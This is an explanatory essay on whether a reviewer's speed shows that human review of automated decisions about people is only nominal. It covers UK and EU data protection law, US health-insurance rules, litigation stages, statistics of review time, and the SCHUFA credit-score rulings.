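# Review speed as evidence that human oversight of automated decisions is only nominal

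## Why does it matter whether a human really made the decision?

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions about people and have a human reviewer approve them. Health insurers handle medical claims this way, and welfare offices and employers handle benefit checks and job applications similarly. The approval has legal consequences because some laws treat human decisions differently from automated ones. When a single reviewer has approved hundreds or thousands of recommendations in a day, people who were refused have argued that the speed alone shows that no person really made the decisions.

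Suppose a patient sends her health insurer a claim for a scan. Software compares the claim with the insurer's coverage rules and recommends refusal. An employee sees the recommendation and clicks "confirm", and a refusal letter goes out under the employee's name. The patient gets the same letter whether the employee read the doctor's notes and agreed with the software or never opened the file.

### Two kinds of rule

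Data protection law in Europe restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The British version, *Article 22A Automated processing and significant decisions*, counts a decision as based solely on automated processing (a *solely automated decision*, to lawyers) if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists three conditions for the rules to apply: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no person has a meaningful part in it. A lender that uses software to refuse loans can hardly dispute the first two conditions, but it can say that an employee was involved. If that involvement was meaningful, the rules do not apply.

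How much the lender gains by this depends on the country. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids solely automated decisions this significant, with a few exceptions. Britain had the same prohibition until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a duty to put safeguards in place, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). So a British lender whose staff click through refusals without looking may have done nothing forbidden, though extra conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. But its decisions are still solely automated, so it owes each applicant safeguards, which it may never have set up because it assumed its staff were deciding.

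Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their software as supporting decisions rather than making them. In 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, and 10% of the large ones did. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and takes this as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement. However, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the regulator their hiring tools merely supported human decisions, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. The 1% figure therefore seems to reflect how businesses label their systems more than how many automate decisions. The same caution applies to a survey the ICO cites, in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check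 its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, because those figures are also self-reported.

The US campaign group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) told the ICO that rules this narrow leave a massive loophole, because a person can press a button while the machine makes every decision that counts. The objection is serious if any click qualifies as human involvement. It is much weaker if regulators enforce the word "meaningful", but then someone has to be able to tell whether the person's involvement was meaningful.

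Several American health insurance laws reserve certain decisions for a qualified person, so clicking to approve without reviewing the case is itself a violation. These decisions concern *medical necessity*, which means whether a patient clinically needed a treatment, and insurance coverage depends on them. California's *SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on this ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity, and must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

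Arizona's legislature decided that a medical director's signature on a denial was not enough. The older rules already required the medical director who made a denial to sign it, according to the Arizona Legislature's (2025) summary of its reform. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, adds that before the insurer may deny a claim on the basis of medical necessity, the medical director must "individually review" the denial, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A federal regulation sets a similar requirement for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver public health insurance to older and disabled Americans. According to the text in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, a physician or other health professional with sufficient expertise must review an adverse medical-necessity decision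 before the plan issues it. Both duties apply only when the insurer intends to refuse, so an Arizona insurer can still pay a claim that no doctor has seen.

The same click can have different results under the two kinds of rule. If the employee in the invented case is a clerk with no medical licence who reads the whole file and has the power to overturn the software, a British regulator might well accept that as human involvement, but in California the insurer has broken the law. If the employee is instead a licensed physician who clicks without reading, the decision becomes a solely automated one in Britain, and the insurer can still try to meet the conditions for such decisions. California and Arizona offer no such fallback, because they don't allow the insurer to let software refuse the claim.

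### From speed to the missing review

In both settings the dispute is about what the reviewer did. In a *nominal review*, a person formally approves a decision without examining it or without being able to change it. The opposite is *meaningful involvement*, a part in the decision that is real enough for the decision to count legally as human. The standard for this varies from law to law. Under the ICO's draft guidance, as summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the reviewer is expected to look at the decision while it can still change, have the power to alter it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer has to do this for every decision, so carefully reviewing a sample of files does not make the decisions on the rest human.

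No one can observe a reviewer's thinking directly, so the evidence is indirect. *Throughput* is the number of decisions a reviewer completes in a given period. *Time per decision* is the time the reviewer spends on one case, which an organisation can log or an outsider can work out from throughput. If the employee in the invented case confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, each takes 72 seconds on average. The *override rate* is the share of the machine's outputs that the reviewer changes. If the employee reverses two of the 400 refusals, the override rate is 0.5%.

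A low override rate is ambiguous evidence on its own, because both excellent software and an inattentive reviewer can produce it. The British regulator took account of this in an early statement of its position. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The override rate is much more informative when the software's error rate is known. If the software errs in one case out of twenty, the day's 400 recommendations contain about 20 mistakes, and a reviewer who changed only two recommendations let at least 18 mistakes through.

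The argument from speed needs no error rate, which is a large part of its appeal. It runs:

1. The reviewer handled so many cases in so many hours.
2. A real review takes longer than that.
3. So no real review took place.

An organisation facing this argument can dispute the count, for instance by saying that the log recorded only the final click and missed earlier reading. But the count often comes from the organisation's own records, which are awkward for it to dispute. It is more natural to challenge the claim about how long a real review takes. Some refusals depend on a single fact, such as whether the policy had lapsed, and a competent person can check one fact in seconds. The software may already have put the right page on the screen, or a colleague may have prepared the file the day before. The organisation can also accept both the count and the claim about review time for the average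 case, but argue that the reviewer may still have read the file of the particular patient who is suing.

Claimants argue that a signature shows who is answerable for a decision but not whether that person examined it. They therefore dispute the organisation's inference that a qualified person decided because a qualified person with authority signed the refusal. To defend the second step of their own argument, claimants need a benchmark for review time, and the wording of the law can supply part of one. A Californian reviewer has to consider a recommendation, a clinical history and individual circumstances, and an expert witness can estimate how long it takes to open and read those. Claimants have less to build on under a rule that requires only "review". None of these American texts states a minimum number of minutes.

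### How far a US lawsuit has to go before anyone finds the facts

Much of the public evidence about review speed comes from American lawsuits, including one against the insurer Cigna over an average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim. The strength of such a figure as evidence depends heavily on the stage the case has reached.

A civil case begins when the plaintiff, the person suing, files a complaint describing the alleged wrong. The defendant can respond by asking the judge to dismiss it. The U.S. Courts' guide for journalists lists the usual grounds: the court has no jurisdiction, the plaintiff suffered no harm traceable to the defendant, or the complaint describes nothing that the law recognises as a wrong. This is the *pleading stage*, and the governing test for the last ground comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim whom federal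 agents detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the Attorney General and the director of the FBI had approved harsh detention because of religion and origin. The Court held, by five votes to four, that his complaint was insufficient. A judge may disregard allegations that merely state a legal conclusion. The judge then assumes that the remaining factual allegations are true and considers whether they make the claim plausible, meaning that they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. Facts "merely consistent with" liability are not enough, according to a passage reprinted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*.

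A speed figure is useful to a plaintiff under this test because the judge has to take a factual allegation, such as "one doctor confirmed 400 refusals on a single day", as true for the time being. The judge can set aside an allegation like "the insurer's doctors did not review claims as the law requires" because it is close to a bare conclusion. The insurer will reply that 400 confirmations are equally consistent with quick but genuine review, and the judge has to decide, largely on experience and common sense, whether the plaintiff's reading is reasonable.

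A judge who lets the case go on has decided only that it can continue. No witness has testified, nobody has checked the log, and the insurer has not yet explained how its reviewers work. When a news report says that a court "allowed" a claim about doctors who spent seconds on each file, the judge has only assumed that the doctors were that fast. A dismissal doesn't prove that the doctors reviewed the files properly either, since a judge can dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether anyone read them.

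The evidence starts to appear in *discovery*, when each side must give the other relevant documents and lawyers question witnesses under oath. In a dispute about review speed, this would include system logs, staffing figures and the reviewers' testimony. But a plaintiff needs convincing facts to get past the pleading stage, which comes before discovery, and the defendant usually has the facts about a reviewer's working day. Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Iqbal*, would have allowed a small amount of discovery first, but under the majority's rule a plaintiff with an insufficient complaint gets none. Even when discovery takes place, the public may not see the results, because reporters have no right to attend the questioning and what the parties exchange does not become part of the trial record.

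Suits over mass refusals usually seek to represent everyone affected, which requires a judge to *certify a class*. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the *Statutory Appendix* (2018) to a Supreme Court filing, sets four conditions. The group must be too large for everyone to join individually, its members must share questions of law or fact, its representatives' legal claims must be typical, and the representatives must protect the group's interests fairly and adequately. An average time per decision helps show that members share a question, because it describes how the insurer treated everyone. It helps less if the insurer can show that reviewers clicked through some kinds of insurance claims and read others.

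Either side can then ask for *summary judgment*, which the judge grants when no dispute of fact requires a trial and the law clearly favours one party. This is the first stage at which a speed figure has to be supported by evidence. If the two sides' experts genuinely disagree about how long a proper review takes, the judge will normally leave the question for *trial*. There the plaintiff must persuade the jury, or a judge sitting alone, that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* also sets out this standard. It is much lower than the criminal one, and an inference from speed could meet it without ruling out every innocent explanation.

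According to the U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. Settlements often keep the evidence and the terms out of public view. A figure for seconds per decision can therefore circulate for years without any court deciding whether it is correct.

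## What does a time-per-decision figure measure?

A time-per-decision figure comes either from a log of how long each file was on the reviewer's screen or from dividing the reviewer's working hours by the number of cases closed. If all the hours are counted, the second method gives the most time the reviewer could have spent per case on average.

A hypothetical reviewer at a health insurer closes 12,000 files in a month of 150 working hours. That is 540,000 seconds, so the reviewer spends at most 45 seconds per file on average. The true average is almost certainly lower, because the 150 hours also include meetings and email.

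*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates review time at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where no software recommends the outcome. Each year the court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests from debt collectors who want to win by default because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each request. The paper calculates that they spend four minutes a case, based on their weekly hours and the weekly number of requests. The files in its sample averaged about 55 pages, and law students trained to check them against detailed guidelines took 14.1 minutes per file.

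### What the two methods leave out

The ceiling is too low if the reviewer worked hours that nobody counted. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* tracked doctors in person during their shifts, but needed computer logs to capture the record-keeping they did afterwards. For the invented reviewer, though, twenty extra hours would raise the ceiling only from 45 to 51 seconds. Averaging six minutes a file would take 1,200 hours, far more than the 744 in a 31-day month.

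A better answer is that colleagues did some of the work. If two assistants spent a total of 300 hours summarising the files, total staff time would be 135 seconds a file, three times the most the reviewer could have spent alone. Whether the assistants' time counts depends on the law. In California, the insurer would have to argue that reading a good summary counts as considering the patient's clinical history.

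Logged time depends on how analysts treat inactivity, even though it looks more precise than a ceiling. Much of the research on this problem comes from health care, where patient-record software logs what staff open and click. If a doctor clicks nothing for three minutes, the log can't show whether the doctor was reading a note or had left the room, so analysts have to choose a cut-off for inactivity. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies and found cut-offs ranging from five seconds to five minutes. A five-second cut-off would exclude the 40 seconds a reviewer spends reading a page without touching the mouse, while a five-minute cut-off would include the four minutes a reviewer spends chatting to a colleague after opening a file.

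Seventeen of the studies warned that their measures may undercount use, and six warned that they may overcount it. Only eight reported checking a measure against another source, such as screen recordings or people's own accounts. The logs also miss work done on paper or in other programs, and several studies noted that the measures covered doctors but not the nurses or scribes who worked with them.

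An organisation whose log shows very short times can therefore fairly ask how the analyst treated pauses. A ceiling is a useful check because it doesn't depend on any cut-off. If the log records 30 hours of activity for the invented reviewer in the month, at most 120 hours of silent reading could be missing.

*Batch sign-off*, which means approving many machine-prepared decisions with one action, distorts both figures. If the reviewer selects 500 files and presses a button once, the log may show ten seconds for all of them, or a fiftieth of a second each. The ceiling is still 45 seconds per file. Neither figure would show whether the reviewer had spent an hour beforehand checking the rule that put those files on one list. To get an average for the files handled individually, an analyst has to remove the batches from both the hours and the count.

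### How much reading fits into 45 seconds

The ceiling is useful only when compared with an estimate of how long a proper review takes. If the reviewer has to read the file, reading speed sets a minimum for that estimate. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. At that average rate, a 1,500-word file takes about 378 seconds to read. If the invented reviewer did nothing but read for all 150 hours, they would get through 1,428 files, or 12% of the total.

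The insurer might reply that an experienced reviewer reads much faster than the average adult. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Words a minute | Seconds for a 1,500-word file | Most files the reviewer could get through in 150 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 175 (slow end of the usual range) | 514 | 1,050 (8.8%) |
| 238 (average) | 378 | 1,428 (11.9%) |
| 300 (fast end of the usual range) | 300 | 1,800 (15%) |
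| 450 (skimming for ideas) | 200 | 2,700 (22.5%) |
| 650 (scanning for particular words) | 138 | 3,900 (32.5%) |
| 800 (laboratory maximum) | 113 | 4,800 (40%) |

Brysbaert reports the skimming and scanning speeds, which are estimates by Carver, an earlier reading researcher. The last row comes from Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, which gives about 800 words a minute as the fastest confirmed reading speed with comprehension, reached in a laboratory that showed words one at a time in the same spot. Even at that speed, the reviewer could not have read most of the files in full.

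The minimum reading time is much less useful when a case depends on a single fact, because a reviewer can read about 180 words in 45 seconds.

Survey researchers already use a minimum time like this to catch people who click through questionnaires. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, flagged any answer that took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question. The 5,523 members of a Dutch panel they studied answered about 15 of 54 questions too fast on average. Persistently fast respondents also gave the same answer all the way down a grid of questions about twice as often as everyone else, which suggests they were saving effort. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be extreme speed together with almost no changes to the machine's output.

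Zhang and Conrad note that quick answers often reflect a simple task and come with fewer errors. They used the threshold to find people who were habitually fast, not to judge single answers. Likewise, a reviewer's speed is better evidence about their habits than about their review of any one patient's file.

### How the average can mislead

Suppose the invented reviewer's log records one second on each of 11,000 files and 529 seconds on each of the other 1,000. The total is still 540,000 seconds, so the average is still 45. The reviewer had time to read each of the 1,000 slow files in full and think about it for two and a half minutes, but only had time to click through the rest. If the reviewer had spent exactly 45 seconds on every file, the average would be the same, but the reviewer would not have read any file in full.

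Kaye and Stern (2025) make this point for judges in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter in the manual on scientific evidence that the Federal Judicial Center (2025) produces with the National Academies. They use smaller numbers, noting that 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 have an average of five, and so do five fives. They also describe *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), in which the U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem with the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. The mean ratio across past awards was 2.90, but the median (the middle value when the values are in order) was only 0.62, possibly because a few awards were very large. The Court relied on the median.

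In the invented month, the median is one second, which describes most claimants' experience much better than the 45-second average does. The 1.2 seconds in the Cigna lawsuit is also an average, so the same caution applies.

The distribution can also help the insurer, because the patient who sues may be one of the 1,000 whose files got nine minutes. A randomly chosen file has a 92% chance of having got one second, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", but many legal philosophers are uneasy about deciding one person's case on a group figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Any one spectator probably didn't pay, but it would be odd if the organisers could win a case against that person on this number alone. If the insurer kept a log, the patient is in a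 better position than the organisers, because she can ask in discovery for the entry on her own file.

### How strongly speed points to a nominal review

One way to weigh a speed figure is to ask how probable it would be if the review was nominal, and how probable if the review was real. Dividing the one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(this speed, if review is nominal) ÷ P(this speed, if review is real)

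A ratio of 1 means that the speed is no help in choosing between the two explanations, and a high ratio favours nominal review. Bayes' theorem then combines the ratio with the prior odds, which are the odds that the review was nominal before anyone looked at its speed:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The ratio depends heavily on how hard the cases are. Suppose that 90% of nominal reviews take 45 seconds or less (all numbers here are invented). In cases that depend on a single fact, perhaps 60% of real reviews are just as quick. The ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5, and someone who started at even odds should be 60% confident that the review was nominal. In cases that require reading 1,500 words, perhaps 1% of real reviews are that quick. The ratio is then 90, and the same person should be about 99% confident.

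The result also depends on the judge's initial estimate. If the judge starts by assuming that one review in ten is nominal, a ratio of 90 raises the probability to about 91%. A lawyer would commit the prosecutor's fallacy by arguing that, because only 1% of real reviews are this fast, there is a 99% chance that this one was nominal. This argument confuses the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence.

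Multiplying the ratio by itself for every fast file would also be a mistake, because the files may not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, where the prosecution multiplied the probabilities of a beard, a moustache and other features to reach odds of one in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because those features tend to occur together. Similarly, if the insurer sends all its easy cases to one reviewer, those files will all be fast for the same innocent reason.

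An expert could get better numbers by timing both kinds of review on a sample of the insurer's files. Survey researchers have done simple versions of this. For *Japanese Translation and Validation of Genomic Knowledge Measure*, five graduate students tapped through the questionnaire on their phones without reading it, and their average time of 40 seconds became the cut-off for unreliable answers. *Determinants of sexual health information-seeking on social media among Chinese college students* set its cut-off at 80 seconds, based on trial interviews with 30 students and the team's judgment of how long attentive reading takes.

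The two sets of times will usually overlap. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) explains that any time limit meant to separate guesses from genuine attempts on a test will misclassify some answers. In an earlier study the error was between 8.0% and 16.4%, depending on the method. People who have stopped trying also sometimes answer slowly, according to *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items*. Similarly, some of the invented reviewer's 529-second files may have been left open while the reviewer took a break.

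The comparison also leaves out reviews that are real but rushed, and the Los Angeles attorneys' reviews may well have been of this kind. Worledge and colleagues checked 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to block it, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the researchers checked. This doesn't show that the attorneys approved requests without looking, because people who rush through 55 pages also miss things. A claimant who proves that a review was rushed still has to persuade the court that it falls short of what the law requires.

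### What a court would need besides the average

To decide whether a short average reflects nominal review, a court would want at least the following:

- The time for each file, with the batch approvals marked, so that the court can see the median and how many files got only a second or two.
- The contents of the files. If the invented reviewer's 1,000 slow files were the difficult ones, the reviewer may have been sorting cases sensibly. If they were no harder than the rest, that explanation fails.
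- What was on the screen. Patient-record systems log which parts of a record each user views, so the log might show that the reviewer never opened the doctor's notes. On the other hand, the software may have shown the relevant passage next to its recommendation, and law students who used such a tool in the Los Angeles project were both faster and more accurate than those without it.
- Separate figures for claims the reviewer paid and claims the reviewer refused.

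*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) would supplement time per decision with the reviewer's correction rate and the reasons for each correction. It also recommends examining individual cases, because a reviewer who changes many outputs isn't necessarily doing a good job.

The split between payments and refusals matters most under rules like Arizona's, which require a doctor's review only for refusals. If the invented reviewer paid 10,000 claims at one second each and refused 2,000 at 265 seconds each, the average would be 45 seconds, and nobody would have a reason to complain about the fast payments. The average would also be 45 seconds if the reviewer spent about 54 seconds on each payment and one second on each refusal, but the insurer would then have great difficulty showing that a doctor had individually reviewed the refusals.

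## When does EU law treat a decision as solely automated although a person was involved?

EU law treats a decision as solely automated if the person who approved it had no real influence on the result. Since a 2023 judgment on credit scores, a computer-generated score can itself count as an automated decision, even if a bank employee later considers the application. Neither test includes review time, so a claimant who relies on it has to show how it relates to the employee's influence on the result.

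### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22(1) of the GDPR is a general prohibition on solely automated decisions with serious effects, and it applies even if the person affected doesn't object. Although the article is worded as a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this interpretation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*.

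Recital 71, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble that explains the rule, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. No person takes part in either decision, so the recital is little help in cases where someone clicked "confirm".

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Recital 71, the person should also have a right to an explanation, and no such decisions should be made about children. If the decision uses sensitive data, the organisation also needs explicit consent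 or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The human intervention among these safeguards comes after the automated decision, so it doesn't turn the original refusal into a human decision. It must still be real. The Information Commissioner's Office, quoting the European guidelines, describes it as a thorough assessment by someone with the authority and capability to change the decision.

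The contract exception matters most to organisations with very large caseloads. A heavy caseload can justify automation under this exception, although a quick click by a member of staff still doesn't count as a human decision. The Working Party gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one position and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Instead of claiming that its staff read everything, the employer can acknowledge the automation, show that no less intrusive method would work (a test of necessity that the European Commission has proposed to change), and offer the safeguards to rejected applicants.

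### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The Working Party says an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Its example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture" to count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) likewise asks for active rather than symbolic participation.

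The Working Party set no minimum time for this review and no maximum caseload. A claimant can still use a speed figure to argue that the reviewer did not meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data. The invented reviewer with 45 seconds per file could not have considered 1,500 relevant words. Speed does not show whether the other requirements were met. A junior clerk who has no power to overturn the software's decision fails the test even after an hour with the file. If the case depends on a single date, a few seconds may be enough for a senior clerk with full powers.

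Claimants can also ask for the data protection impact assessment, which an organisation must write before starting risky processing of personal data. In its guidelines, the Working Party expects the organisation to record there how much a human is involved and at what stage. If a lender wrote that its staff examine every application in full, a log of ten-second reviews would cast doubt on that statement.

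One of the Working Party's examples looks less secure now than it did in 2017. The Working Party compared a loan decision that an algorithm makes and sends out with one that a human makes "based on a profile produced by purely automated means". Only the algorithm's decision was supposed to fall under Article 22. The *SCHUFA* judgment concerned a decision almost exactly like the human's, and the Court found an automated decision earlier in the process.

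### The loan that OQ did not get

SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies businesses with credit scores. It estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the Court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only sent information to its business partners, in this case the lender, and that they made the actual decisions.

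OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. In this kind of procedure, the national court establishes the facts and the Court of Justice interprets EU law.

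The Court of Justice of the European Union divided Article 22(1) into three conditions, all of which a claimant must meet:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but recital 71 extends it to "a measure", and the Court considered it broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, and the Wiesbaden court had described the production of the score as automated.
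3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases, and this was enough.

The score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The prohibition then covers the agency unless an exception applies.

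For the second condition, the Court looked for human involvement only in the production of the score, where there was none. It therefore did not have to ask the usual questions about reviewers, such as whether a bank employee had opened OQ's file or how long the employee had spent on it.

The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. The only provision that might do so was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, and the judges already had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. If section 31 did not authorise the scoring, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would be breaking the prohibition on solely automated decisions. The Court also accepted, without testing it, the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse loans in "almost all cases", so claimants in later disputes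 would have to establish how strongly a lender relied on the score.

### Reliance instead of effort

Suppose that 100 people with low scores apply to a bank for loans. The loan officer spends 20 minutes on each application but refuses 98 of them because the bank expects staff to follow the score. Although the review is slow, the score determines nearly every outcome, so the score may still be an automated decision under *SCHUFA*.

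An officer at another bank spends only 30 seconds on each application but lends to 40 of the 100 because their payslips show a steady income. A claimant would struggle to show that the score had determined the outcome, even if the review was hurried.

A high rate of agreement is as ambiguous here as a low override rate, because the slow officer might have refused the same 98 people without seeing a score. A better check is to look at applicants whose other documents conflict with their score. Suppose 30 of the 100 had strong incomes, and the slow officer refused 29 of them and 69 of the 70 with weak incomes. The refusal rates are 97% and 99%, so a strong income made almost no difference, and it is hard to believe that the officer gave it any weight.

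Review speed can help show that an officer relied strongly on a score, though it is not enough on its own. An officer who spent five seconds on an application probably took in little besides the score, which makes strong reliance more likely. But a bank cannot rebut a claim of strong reliance merely by showing that its officers work slowly.

### How claimants can prove what happened inside a bank

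After the judgment, German courts disagreed about how much evidence of reliance a claimant needs. Courts of first instance tended to be generous to claimants, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg concluded that the score was clearly a determining criterion, because SCHUFA sells it and because of letters from banks. The court accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal.

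Some appeal courts were stricter. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg, OLG Nürnberg (2025), did not consider it enough that a score might influence a lender, and saw no automated decision if the recipient used the score only as one criterion. The Munich court, OLG München (2025), saw no basis for a blanket ban on scoring when the claimant had not shown a specific fault in how the agency handled the individual case.

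Under the strict approach, claimants need evidence that they can rarely get, because they have no access to the bank's internal rules and files. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made their task much easier on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that the claimant had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to businesses about him over twelve months. The probabilities it sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain the spread. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain more, and considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimant.

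The federal judges disagreed with the Dresden court on that point. They considered every calculation of a score a decision, but held that it significantly affects a person only if a third party relies largely on the score to decide about a contract. They sent this case and three similar ones back to the Dresden court for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) also reported.

To establish reliance, a claimant now has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that a refusal or other adverse decision followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the company based its decision largely on the score, and the agency has to undermine that presumption. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Pfitzer is more cautious, saying that the burden stays with the claimant in principle but the presumption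 makes it easier to meet.

This inference is drawn from the time between the arrival of the score and the refusal, rather than from the speed of the review. A loan officer may have worked for hours in between. The agency would also find the presumption hard to rebut alone. It could argue that the bank refused because of the applicant's income, or that the bank often lends to people with similar scores, but it would need the bank's records to prove either.

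According to Pfitzer, the federal judges also said that a bank's legal duty to assess creditworthiness itself is no evidence of how much weight the score has in practice. SCHUFA's side had cited this duty, which German banks have under banking law, as a reason to doubt that the score determines the decision. Organisations with human reviewers often make this kind of argument. The judges' reasoning also applies to a job description or a signature, which shows that someone was supposed to decide but not whether they did.

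### The right to an explanation

Much of this litigation is about information. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person who is subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An organisation that persuades a court that a human made the decision therefore also avoids this duty.

The Court of Justice explained the duty to explain automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Pfitzer adds that it doesn't have to provide a complex formula or describe every step in the calculation. A court or regulator has to weigh any trade secrets against the person's interests.

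German courts have applied this to SCHUFA. In LG Bayreuth (2025), the regional court required SCHUFA to explain how each kind of input data affected the score and with what weight. It also considered damages possible if opaque automated processing leaves a person feeling powerless. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which had referred OQ's case, ruled in November 2025 on a consumer who failed to get a loan after scoring 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA's generic explanations inadequate and required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA provide proper ones.

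Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also made the right to an explanation depend on how heavily a third party relies on the automated result. A company had asked whether it had to explain itself merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The court repeated the *SCHUFA* test, under which profiling is itself an automated decision if it largely guides what a third party does. The test has also been applied outside credit, to an Austrian computer assessment of job-seekers.

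Hubrig objects that under the October 2026 judgments, people can demand a full explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of a score. That seems a fair criticism if the aim is to let people find errors in time. SCHUFA says it calculates its basic score only to inform the person and never sends it to a business. If so, nobody can rely on this score to refuse a contract, and under the federal judges' reading, the person has no right to an explanation of it.

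The German legislature has written a new scoring rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which Hubrig dates to 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of restoring legal certainty after *SCHUFA* but complained that the draft would not achieve it. If the section meets the conditions for a national exception, an agency can lawfully produce scores on which lenders rely strongly, but the scores would still be automated decisions and the safeguards would still apply.

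### Does the ruling stretch the word "decision"?

In ordinary language, a credit agency that sends a number to a bank has not decided anything. Verfassungsblog (2023) questioned whether a score can be a decision and pointed out that the Court relied on a finding of fact about what banks do with it. SCHUFA could therefore make a prohibited decision by sending a score to a bank that follows it, but not by sending the same score to a bank that treats it as a minor factor, and it might not know which bank does which.

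The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The applicant might never learn why the loan was refused, and companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

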